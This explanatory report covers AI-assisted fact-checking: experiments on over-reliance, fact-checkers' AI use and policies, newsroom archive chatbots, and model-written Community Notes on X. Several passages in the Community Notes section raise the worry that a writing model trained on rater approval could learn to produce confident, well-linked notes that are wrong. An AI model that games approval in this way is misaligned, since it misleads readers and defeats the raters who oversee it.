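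The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the explanations missed far more errors. They made up for it by accepting about 98 percent of the correct answers, compared with 84 percent for people who saw passages. If these rates held for a better model, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than passages once the model was right more than about 74 percent of the time. But if the model was right 95 percent of the time, people reading explanations would also be right about 95 percent of the time, which they could match by accepting every answer without reading the explanation.

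Passages were a good compromise for simple answers such as a place name. For answers that summarised the article or listed several points, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. Three paragraphs can easily leave out part of what a summary covers, which may also be why people shown passages rejected so many correct answers.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such harm from explanations. They gave 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. The researchers also varied whether the verdict was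 right and whether the certainty was high or low (a 3×2×2 design). For each claim, participants chose to use the model's verdict or do more research.

Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. They used 39 percent of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32 percent when given an explanation of the certainty, and 36 percent in the control group. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

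The results most likely conflict because participants in *Show me the evidence* could compare the explanation with the documents, while in Irons and colleagues' experiment the explanation replaced the article. The explanations also differed. Irons and colleagues instructed their model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its explanations sometimes contradicted the answer anyway. They told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer, so people had some reason to take the explanation as a second opinion. In *Show me the evidence*, the explanations pointed to particular parts of the documents, and some participants wrote that this helped them spot the model's errors.

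The response options may also have affected the results, because cautious participants could choose "do more research" without penalty whenever they had a doubt. Since every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance.

The study shows that people will open evidence when it is close at hand, as 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Explanations lowered that share, from 83 percent in the control group to 55 to 57 percent in the two groups given explanations. An explanation can therefore reduce checking even if it does not measurably worsen the decision.

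For claims about numbers, a table or chart of the underlying data can serve the same purpose as a passage. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser extension that offered an AI verdict, a chatbot, the dataset as a table, and a tool for drawing charts. Some started with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some did the reverse, and others used both side by side. They mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that people will use the data if it is in front of them.

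### Labels that tell people how sure to be

A chatbot company could also attach a label such as "high confidence" to each answer, which takes no effort to read. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, some had source icons, and some had neither. Half the answer versions were wrong, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day.

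Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average on a five-point scale, and of wrong ones at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77. The indicator made about as much difference as whether the answer was right, even though the researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness. After participants learned the right answer, the kind of indicator no longer affected their trust.

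The experiment measured participants' impressions, not whether they checked answers, because they couldn't click on a screenshot and had no decision to make. Interviews with eight AI users suggest that a label might discourage checking. One interviewee expected a very confident chatbot to have already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Interviewees also asked for excerpts showing which source each part of an answer came from. Fok and Weld's argument supports this kind of help.

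### What people report and what they do

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 24 percent said they rarely or never did. A quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources.

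How often people say they check depends on how the question is asked. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 13 percent wrote that they "always" checked. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the same month, and only 14 (1.4 percent) said they always did. That survey asked how often people took each of seven specific steps, such as reviewing the sources, which probably made it harder to answer "always" as a statement of principle.

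Studies that observe people's behaviour find less checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded how they used the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22 percent and clicking about 12 percent. Satisfaction was still high. The sample is tiny, but *Show me the evidence* cites earlier experiments in which people followed links only 10 to 28 percent of the time.

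The surveys and the click counts may both be right. Most people check some answers, but any particular answer has a good chance of going unchecked. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully report checking "sometimes", and someone who runs their own search doesn't need to click the chatbot's links. In Yazan and colleagues' browser experiment, most participants opened ordinary web pages at least once, but fewer than half did so for every question.

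The people Kelley and colleagues surveyed gave sensible reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for unimportant things, and some had come to trust it after finding few mistakes. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". About 11 percent checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit misses errors that are hard to detect.

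### Making people think first

Designers can also add friction, a deliberate obstacle that slows people down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In a commit-first design, a person has to record her own judgment before she sees the model's. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, people made better decisions with Buçinca and colleagues' designs than with explanations when the AI's suggestions were wrong. People already inclined to reason things through benefited most.

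In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for a described illness before hearing an AI's recommendation. They took 2.7 seconds on average to make a final decision when the AI agreed with them and 6.0 seconds when it didn't. This suggests that forming a judgment first gives people a reason to pause over the model's errors, except when they have made the same mistake.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in its review of the field that designs that reduced over-reliance often struck people as frustrating or cumbersome. Such designs can also slow decisions without clearly improving accuracy. Benk (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared an AI that recommended an answer with a design that had people weigh hypotheses. Decisions took 28.9 seconds with the recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the hypotheses,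 but accuracy did not differ significantly.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six kinds of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One kind required people to draft their own response before the chatbot replied. It raised frustration the least, but it was the only kind that did not improve people's memory of what they had written. Tasks took longer on average with every kind of friction than with no chatbot. Another kind required prompts of at least 20 words, and one participant met the requirement by typing strings of repeated letters.

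A gentler version gives people only part of an explanation, which reduced over-reliance in two experiments described in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 and 210 participants. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of another, in which people judged claims better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question. But companies may hesitate to add even mild obstacles, because people tend to abandon everyday products that demand mental effort. A reader who wants to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can do so without special software.

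### A routine for checking a chatbot's answer

Nobody seems to have tested the following steps together. They are too slow to use on every idle question, but they suit a claim that somebody is about to repeat or act on.

1. Choose what to check by how much a mistake would matter. Waiting until an answer looks suspicious lets through the subtle errors that Kelley and colleagues warn about.
2. Before reading the answer, decide whether the claim is probably true and what evidence would settle it. For the councillor's post, that would be a police count for the whole city. Buçinca and colleagues' results support committing first, and naming the evidence guards against accepting an answer just because it agrees.
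3. Ask the chatbot for the exact passage, a link and a page number, and ignore its confidence. The passage makes the answer cheaper to check, while readers of explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment accepted most of the wrong answers.
4. Open the link and find the passage. A citation alone proves little, since Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots' citation rates did not track their accuracy. If the answer summarises a document, read the whole document, because that is where excerpts and explanations served people worst.
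5. If the source is a news report, follow it to the document or data behind it. A matching passage shows only that the chatbot copied the report correctly.
6. If the passage is missing or doesn't support the answer, leave the chat and search elsewhere. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the people who over-relied most kept going back to the model whenever they had a problem, while those who relied on it least tended to consult it once and then work on their own.

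## What professional fact-checkers hand to models and what they keep

Professional fact-checkers use models for many of the tasks around a fact-check but still decide the verdict themselves. In February 2026 the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its signatories about the previous year. Of the 141 organisations that responded, 137 answered most of the questions about AI. More than half (53.3 percent) had integrated AI tools into their work, and another 27.7 percent had tested tools without adopting them. Only 5.1 percent used no AI at all, down from 20 percent in 2024.

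Research was the most common use of AI among fact-checking organisations, at 77.4 percent, followed by translation at 55.5 percent. Fewer organisations used it to produce images, video or audio (37.2 percent) or to write and edit (30.7 percent). An organisation where one reporter summarises documents with ChatGPT counts the same in these figures as one that builds its own software. Although use has grown, the share of fact-checkers expecting AI to lead their work within three years fell from 12.9 to 5.8 percent.

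Interviews suggest that fact-checkers settled on this division of labour early. For *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations between October 2023 and January 2024. All of them considered human review of AI-generated content non-negotiable. Their organisations already used models for transcription and translation, but having a model draft fact-checks was mostly an idea for the future.

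Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations in mid-2025 for *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*. Some organisations had already built their own systems, including public chatbots, but the interviewees still described models as assistants in work that people led. They complained of invented facts, sources they could not trace, and uneven results across languages.

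### One claim from start to finish

Suppose the councillor repeats her claim that violent crime is up 40 percent, this time well into a two-hour podcast. She adds that a Dutch city has seen the same rise.

Software transcribes podcasts so that reporters don't have to listen to them in full. Full Fact reports that its tool found the relevant part of a two-hour podcast that contained serious vaccine misinformation. Its fact-checkers then watch or listen to the passage themselves to make sure they understand the claim. A transcript that leaves out a phrase such as "in one district" could make an accurate statement false.

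The next step is to notice the claim. Full Fact's software splits news, broadcasts and social media posts into about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, and a model labels each claim by type, such as a quantity, a cause or a prediction. Full Fact says removing predictions and other claims that checkers rarely want cuts hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. The councillor's sentence stays in because it contains a quantity.

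The software also ranks the remaining claims. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, describes a harm score that combines how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. The ranking therefore depends partly on a rough estimate of truth, though people make the final judgment. If the model wrongly rates the councillor's figure as probably true, the claim may rank too low for anyone to check it. People choose from the list because they know things the score may not reflect, such as that the council votes on police funding next week.

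Matching software then compares the sentence with earlier fact-checks. Full Fact's first version converted sentences into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looked for vectors pointing in similar directions. It often confused different people or places, so the developers added a component that compares names. They have since added a generative model, which needs fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages. If Full Fact had already checked the figure in the councillor's post, an alert would let staff ask her to stop repeating it. A person still has to confirm that the two claims are the same, because "this year" can refer to a different year in each.

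For the Dutch comparison, a model can translate the local police force's web pages and suggest search terms. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees had trained a model to write search queries in languages the fact-checker did not speak, a job that would have taken hours by hand. The checker still has to open the Dutch source and, if the verdict depends on the wording, should consult a Dutch speaker. In the network's survey, 36.5 percent of organisations named poor support for languages other than English as a problem.

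To weigh the evidence, the reporter can have a model summarise the police bulletin and point to the robbery figures that produced the 40 percent, but still reads those figures and contacts the statistics office and the councillor. People also choose which experts to consult. One interviewee doubted that a model would consider whether an expert had been disgraced.

Fact-checkers keep the verdict for several reasons. Two of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees said that 90 percent accuracy was not enough, and another said that a fact-checking organisation struggles to recover from a big mistake. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), which draws on the same set of interviews, quotes a fact-checker who said that "human judgment should guide the final decision". Editors also have to defend the choice between "false" and "misleading" for the councillor's figure, both to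 her and to readers.

Fact-checkers' use of models varies most in writing. Some of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees used ChatGPT to polish text or make dense passages easier to read, but many were deeply uncomfortable with letting it write a fact-check. *Fact-checking* (Fengler, 2026) reports on a comparison of fact-checkers' accounts with the guidelines of 18 organisations, many of which ban producing content automatically.

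A model can also look for mistakes in a human-written draft. The German magazine Der Spiegel has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments but publishes too many articles to check them all. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes how the magazine's checkers paste an article into a tool that highlights possible errors and offers sources for checking them. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, and any error the tool misses was already in the article. The main danger is that checkers might read the unmarked sentences less carefully.

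After publication, the matching software keeps searching for repeats of the councillor's claim. It can do this even during live broadcasts, because it only has to match statements to a claim that people have already checked. Staff decide whether to contact her or a newspaper that repeated her claim, and correct their own article if they got something wrong.

### When handing over a task saves work

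A model saves work only if the time spent getting its output and checking it is less than the time a person would need to do the task by hand. Errors that slip through also have a cost, so the full condition is

m + c + e × K < h

Here m is the time spent using the model, c is the time spent checking and correcting its output, and h is the time the task takes by hand. The variable e is the number of extra errors that reach the public compared with doing the task by hand, and K is the harm from one such error, expressed as time.

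A model's transcript is usually much quicker to check than to produce by hand. Typing out a podcast might take a day, while checking the one passage that an article quotes takes a few minutes. Search results are often quicker to check too, since finding a police bulletin may take an hour and opening it takes seconds. A verdict usually isn't, because checking it properly means reading the bulletin and calling the statistics office, which is most of the original job. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees said of leads and answers from ChatGPT that "it's just as quick for us to go and find it", since the team would double-check them anyway.

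For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed nine managers and journalists at the Norwegian broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet between January and November 2025. In January, managers at three of the four organisations expected to offer readers chatbots about that September's parliamentary election. All four dropped their plans for AI-powered party quizzes because the systems were not accurate enough and readers showed little interest.

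NRK and TV2 hired companies to develop live fact-checking of political debates. NRK's manager said that a debate might contain 300 claims, perhaps three of them worth checking, and that the system could not identify those three. In another NRK project, on TikTok videos, a model made fact-checks easy to produce, but checking each one took as much work as before. Staff could not review 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand, just as they could not watch 10,000 videos.

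The newsrooms fell back on ordinary party quizzes, which ask voters about political issues and show which parties agree with them. Journalists used AI behind the scenes to prepare the quizzes. NRK's quiz maker, the most experienced of those interviewed, gave up on the tool because correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had expanded the quiz because it believed AI would save time, so he was left with what he called "an insane amount of work".

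TV2 assigned its quiz to a student intern because its experienced political journalists had other tasks. She liked a tool that linked its answers to the party programmes, but she asked follow-up questions only when something looked wrong. The quiz ended up with four or five errors, and people completed it 918,000 times. An economics journalist also caught a question containing a phrase that opponents of the wealth tax use as an argument.

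A few such errors can cancel out the time a model saves. Suppose a quiz needs 200 party positions, and each takes ten minutes by hand or three minutes with a model, including checking. The model saves 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. If it lets through five more errors than working by hand, it still saves time only if each extra error takes less than 280 minutes to deal with on average. Responding to one angry party could take longer than that, and the errors may also reduce readers' trust.

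Spending less time on checks reduces c but can increase e. Dagbladet's journalist put questions to two AI systems and checked the facts where their answers differed. This catches many errors quickly but misses any that both systems make.

Reisjå and Løvlie worry most about a long-term problem they call a "Catch-22". Newsrooms rely on experienced staff to catch a model's errors, but people gain that experience by doing the work that the model now does. The risk is plausible, and TV2's intern shows how AI can make an employer more willing to do without experience. But interviews with nine people over ten months can't show that anyone's skills declined.

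### What two written policies allow

In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 50.4 percent of organisations had formal guidelines on AI, up from 32 percent in 2024, and another 27 percent were preparing them. Full Fact's guidelines, *How we use AI in our editorial work*, are short and fairly general. Under them, people write every fact-check, and at least two senior colleagues review it. Staff must fully verify any research done with AI before using it, and at least one person must review any other content that AI helped to produce. Within those limits, Full Fact allows itself to experiment.

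NewsGuard sets different AI rules for different tasks. AI may not draft its journalism and plays no part in judging how well a news site meets NewsGuard's criteria. Analysts may use AI to search, but they must cite the direct source, which is close to the Associated Press's rule on unvetted material. AI may translate a finished report if a native speaker then checks every line. For copy-editing, it may only suggest changes in a bulleted list, which a person accepts or rejects. This is sensible, because a model that returned a whole rewritten article could alter a figure without the editor noticing.

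Breaches of NewsGuard's rules are easier to recognise than breaches of Full Fact's, but Full Fact's rules will need fewer revisions as the tools change. Neither document shows what staff do under pressure. The comparison Fengler describes found no fundamental conflict between guidelines and practice, but it relied on fact-checkers' own accounts of what they do.

Rules on telling readers about AI have been harder to keep. At the start of 2025, all four Norwegian newsrooms required clear labels on content made with AI. Dagbladet dropped its labels during the year because so much of its writing involved AI. None of the four party quizzes carried a label. NRK's manager said readers became more sceptical when they learned AI had been involved.

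Of the 130 fact-checking organisations that answered the network's question about disclosure, 40 percent said they tell readers when they make significant use of AI in a fact-check. Only 4.6 percent said they don't, and 51.5 percent said the question did not apply to them. Since nearly all the organisations surveyed use AI for something, many must consider their own use insignificant, and readers have no way to check that judgement.

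### Chatbots that answer from a newsroom's archive

Some of the same organisations offer chatbots to the public. NewsGuard's chatbot bases its answers on 12,000 sources that the company's staff have vetted and on a database of more than 64,000 examples of false claims. The model writes the answer, but people have already chosen the sources and recorded which claims are false.

Rappler, a Philippine news organisation that also publishes fact-checks, launched a chatbot called Rai in its app in October 2024. GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* reports that Rai draws only on more than 400,000 published stories and on vetted datasets, such as election results. Rappler organises much of this material in a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and events and the connections between them. Rai is supposed to add new stories every 15 minutes. It links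 to its sources and can reply that it does not know. Rappler's corrections policy covers Rai's answers.

Despite these safeguards, Rai made a basic mistake. *Fact-checking leaders discuss opportunities and pitfalls of AI* (Nyariki, 2025) reports that Rai gave Gemma Mendoza, the Rappler manager responsible for it, an answer that wrongly described her as a widow, because it had merged two people with overlapping names. This could have happened even if every source was accurate. Mendoza's team improved how the system distinguishes names, set it to answer only when its confidence was high, and made the links to sources clearer. She also kept Rai in a single monitored chat room and reviewed every response, which is a lot of work for a tool meant to serve the public.

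Rai also stopped adding new stories for several weeks one July, so some answers were out of date. Archives also have gaps. A journalism professor who tested the Financial Times's chatbot found that it seemed unable to give the number of cars Tesla sold in 2024. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard told GIJN that a newsroom that has covered only the controversies in a field may also get skewed answers.

An archive chatbot can deliver an old fact-check to somebody who would never have searched for it, and DeVerna and colleagues' experiment showed how well models do when they are given the relevant fact-check. But if a councillor made a claim this morning, the archive probably has nothing on it, and the chatbot's best possible answer is "I don't know".

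### The case for handing over more

The condition compares a model with a person doing the same task, but professionals leave many claims unchecked, including more than half of the election rumours that Wack, Duskin and Hodel studied. Their capacity is also shrinking. In the network's survey, 38.3 percent of organisations cut full-time staff in 2025 and only 23.4 percent added any. For a claim that no one would otherwise check, an imperfect verdict within a minute may be better than none.

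Models have also improved quickly. Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees were judging the systems of 2023. The 2024 survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* describes work on models for every core task, from detecting claims and finding evidence to verifying claims and drafting whole articles. Professionals also make mistakes and often disagree, so a rule that only people may give verdicts could eventually protect jobs more than accuracy. On this view, organisations should publish labelled model verdicts on low-stakes claims and regularly check a sample of them.

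Full Fact's work on government promises shows that greater accuracy does not automatically save much labour. The charity set out to track about 300 Labour Party pledges from before Britain's 2024 election. One model suggests questions that each pledge raises, and another searches for news about the pledge. According to JournalismAI's *Full Fact*, the charity and Cambridge University raised the system's accuracy from 50 to 80 percent. An early version treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as progress on a national education pledge.

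If those percentages applied to one update on each of 300 pledges, the number of wrong updates would fall from 150 to 60. Staff would have fewer to correct, but they would still have to read all 300 because they wouldn't know which ones were wrong. The same would be true at 98 percent accuracy, when six would be wrong. Checking a sample would show how often the system fails but miss most of the failures. Full Fact could stop reading every update only if it accepted a few errors on its website, and its staff told JournalismAI that they would not accept them.

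That standard makes sense for an organisation whose readers expect a checked verdict. It is less persuasive for claims that would otherwise get no answer, provided readers know that no person has checked the verdict and the organisation knows how often the model gets such claims wrong. Tests on old claims can't supply that error rate, as one of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees also pointed out, because the refutations are already online.

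A newsroom could measure the rate on its own work. Before each fact-check, a colleague would put the claim to a model and hide the answer from the reporter until publication. Full Fact's before-and-after trial came close to this, but a newsroom would also need to count the correct answers.

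## Community Notes: models write, people rate

Professional fact-checkers use models but leave the verdict to their own staff. On X, models now write many Community Notes, and volunteers decide which the public sees. X's slogan for this in July 2025 was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", as quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025).

### How X ranks notes

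Suppose two people propose notes on the councillor's post. The first note accuses her of frightening voters with a made-up number. The second links to the police bulletin and explains that the 40 percent rise was in robberies in one district. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0.

Of the 100 people who rate both notes, 80 usually side with the councillor's opponents and 20 with her supporters. The 80 all find the first note helpful, and the 20 all find it unhelpful. In each group, 70 percent find the second note helpful. A simple count of helpful ratings would favour the first note by 80 to 70.

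X's method favours the second. The software looks for numbers that best reproduce all the ratings people have given, using this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and i(rater) is how much more or less generous this rater is. The two f values stand for the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant. The software has no data on how anyone votes, so it infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, and in practice they line up closely with left and right. The note's score is i(note), the part of its approval that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains.

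In the example, let f(rater) be −1 for opponents and +1 for supporters, and let μ + i(rater) be 0.4 for everyone. Opponents give the first note an average rating of 1 and supporters give it 0, so 0.4 + i(note) − f(note) = 1 and 0.4 + i(note) + f(note) = 0. The note's score, i(note), is therefore 0.1, and its slant, f(note), is −0.5. Both groups give the second note an average of 0.7, so its score is 0.3 and its slant is 0. If X displayed notes that scored above 0.25, only the second would appear.

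A built-in penalty also pulls scores towards zero, most strongly when a note has few ratings. If the penalty had the weight of five ratings and the averages stayed the same, the second note would score 0.20 (0.3 × 10/15) after ten ratings, too low for the note to appear, and 0.29 (0.3 × 100/105) after a hundred.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be rated "helpful" and about five to be rated "not helpful". Until then it stays in a queue called "needs more ratings". According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, the queue also holds notes that most raters liked but whose support came mainly from one side. In 2025, Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reported that roughly 90 percent of notes never appear.

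### Why let models write but not rate?

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that people and models should both write notes but only people should rate them. They argued that readers trust a note because people with different views approved it, whoever drafted it. If so, a platform can automate the drafting without losing that trust. Three of the co-authors worked on Community Notes at X.

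Drafting is also where a model saves the most time, because it can quickly search and summarise widely available information. People would still write notes on breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how an audience interprets them. Human ratings could train the models to write better notes.

This is a good argument about legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the notes will be accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained to please raters might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. They also worried that models would produce more notes than people could rate, and that volunteers would lose interest.

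### The entry test and the quota

An AI note writer must qualify before raters see its notes. Miller and colleagues describe three checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. In the third check, a small model predicts whether raters will find each note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the bottom twentieth.

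None of these checks shows whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, 32 had gone on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

After that, the number of notes a writer may propose each day depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all notes

In the field study by Li and Bakker, 13.07 percent of all the model's notes, including those still waiting for ratings, were rated helpful and 1.12 percent not helpful. The hit rate is the difference between the two, 11.95 percent. Under X's rules of June 2026, a hit rate of 10 percent allowed a writer 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allowed the maximum of 500. The formula gives about 108 notes a day for 11.95 percent, though X leaves some little-seen notes out of its calculation and limits how quickly a writer can expand.

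The standard is high compared with what people achieve. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4 percent were rated helpful and 9.0 percent not helpful, which gives a hit rate (helpful minus not helpful) of 1.4 percent. An AI writer with the same hit rate would get roughly the minimum quota of five notes a day.

X also supplies AI note writers with posts, in four lists. The smallest list held about 428 posts a day for which several users had requested a note. The largest held about 24,000 a day, including posts under which someone had asked Grok whether they were true, so requests to the chatbot now help determine which posts AI note writers see.

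### Three months of model-written notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered the evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The AI writer skipped 29.0 percent of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9 percent for lack of evidence. Li and Bakker then compared its notes with human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

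| | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Became helpful, so X displayed them | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Became not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Hit rate | 11.95% | 13.89% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Individual raters preferred the model's notes, yet X displayed a smaller share of them than of human notes. Timing probably explains much of this difference. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so where a post had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the scoring penalty for having few ratings then holds down their scores.

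To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes scored significantly higher than the human notes, as the last row shows. With these scores, 2.40 percent of the model's notes would have reached helpful status, against 1.89 percent of the human notes, but that difference could be due to chance. So the study doesn't establish that X would have displayed more of the model's notes if they had arrived earlier.

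The preference for the model's notes was also smaller than the headline result suggests. When the same person rated a model's note and a human one on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0 percent of the time. They rated the model's note higher in 15.8 percent of comparisons and the human note higher in 13.2 percent.

The model's advantage also varied across the political spectrum. On the scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The fitted curve implies that strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes.

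When raters gave reasons, they credited the model's notes with good sources more often than those written by people (58.2 percent against 51.2 percent) and complained less about opinion or speculation. But among ratings short of fully helpful, they marked the two kinds "incorrect" about equally often, 24.0 percent for the model and 22.6 percent for people. The model's advantage seems to have been in sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters found fewer errors.

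Raters also called the model's notes unnecessary more often than human notes, in 36.6 percent of such ratings compared with 25.7 percent. The model sometimes took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. Some human notes also relied on a chatbot, with 2.6 percent linking to Grok.

R Street Institute found the opposite pattern for display. In the seven months to March 2026, 18.0 percent of all AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of all human notes. But the AI and human notes were on different posts. People may write about posts that hardly anyone sees, and 17.6 percent of their notes did not call the post misleading, so X could not display them. Excluding those notes raises the human rate to about 10.8 percent. Li and Bakker's study is the fairer test of writing ability because its AI and human notes were on the same posts.

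### X's own writer

AI-written notes grew from a small share of the notes readers saw to about half in little more than six months. In November 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* identified eight AI accounts that together wrote 5 to 10 percent of visible notes each day. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* put the share written by eight AI contributors at 50.3 percent in the first three weeks of May 2026.

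The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. Miller and colleagues are part of the company's Community Notes team. In four weeks of June 2026, the AI writer proposed 41 percent of all notes and wrote 52 percent of those that X displayed, while using only 22 percent of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had proposed notes only from AI writers, 30 percent only from people, and 28 percent from both.

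Miller and colleagues infer from the 42 percent that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have noticed the post. The company's writer is fast, so some people may have been about to write a note themselves when its note appeared. On posts where it and another writer both had a surviving note, its note came first 60 percent of the time. If people would have covered some of those posts anyway, the 42 percent overstates the extra coverage. The number of helpful notes per day is better evidence that AI adds coverage. It rose 86 percent between the start of September 2025 and September 2026, although AI writers may not account for the whole rise.

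Indicator objected that a handful of bots had taken over a project meant to broaden the range of voices. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that people clearly valued the AI notes. Human contributions were already concentrated. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that the top 1 percent of authors had written 36 percent of helpful notes since 2024, although those authors did not all work for the platform's owner.

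### What the raters control

Raters do stop bad notes, including an AI-written one, found by the Columbia Journalism Review, that called Donald Trump a private citizen. But they control only which notes X displays. A screenshot of the AI-written draft that misdated the Boston crowd spread even though raters never approved the draft. A NewsGuard editor told the Columbia Journalism Review that she could not remember an unfinished note spreading this way before. The bot later proposed a correction that included a screenshot of its own mistake.

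Models also remove notes, both before people rate them and after the first few ratings. On the largest list of posts, the company's system drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks and submitted notes for 8,981, after filters removed drafts that seemed unlikely to succeed. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three if it looks likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, and the model takes account of raters' viewpoints, but it may delete a sound note before ten people have rated it.

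A helpful rating also doesn't mean that a note is true. The score measures approval across viewpoints, which reflects accuracy only if raters notice errors. There is some evidence that they do. A 2024 study by Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study covered one subject and predates the AI writers, and no comparable figure seems to exist for displayed AI notes.

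The worry about AI notes is greater because the company trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful. If raters approve notes with a confident tone and three links even when the links don't support the claim, the model will learn to write notes like that. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that raters could make this mistake, because participants accepted many wrong answers that came with a convincing explanation. Volunteer raters may be more careful than paid participants, but nobody has tested that here.

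X's writer has one useful defence, a filter that compares posts containing pictures or video with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that footage is old, the source must show the same footage. Such a filter could well have stopped the Boston note, but it is still a model checking a model, and it doesn't cover text-only posts.

Raters can also be biased or act in organised groups. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) fed simulated ratings into X's published algorithm and found that a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. These simulations show that the algorithm has this weakness, but not how often anyone exploits it.

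### One owner, and no notes for true posts

SpaceXAI owns the main writer, the chatbot and the platform, and it sets the entry test, the quota and the ranking rules. It has published the ratings and the code for the writer and the ranking, so outsiders can check much of what it does. Its writer uses the same public interface and has the same quota as other writers. But X forbids developers to train large models on its content, while the company's writer uses a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, an advantage competitors may find hard to match. Common ownership also makes it easier to count the same evidence twice, since Grok's answer and a note from the company's writer may come from closely related models.

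X will not display a note confirming that a post is true, however highly people rate it. According to Wack and Warren, X stopped assigning any status to such notes in March 2022, after raters often objected that the post did not need a note. It resumed later that year, but these notes still could not receive "helpful" status.

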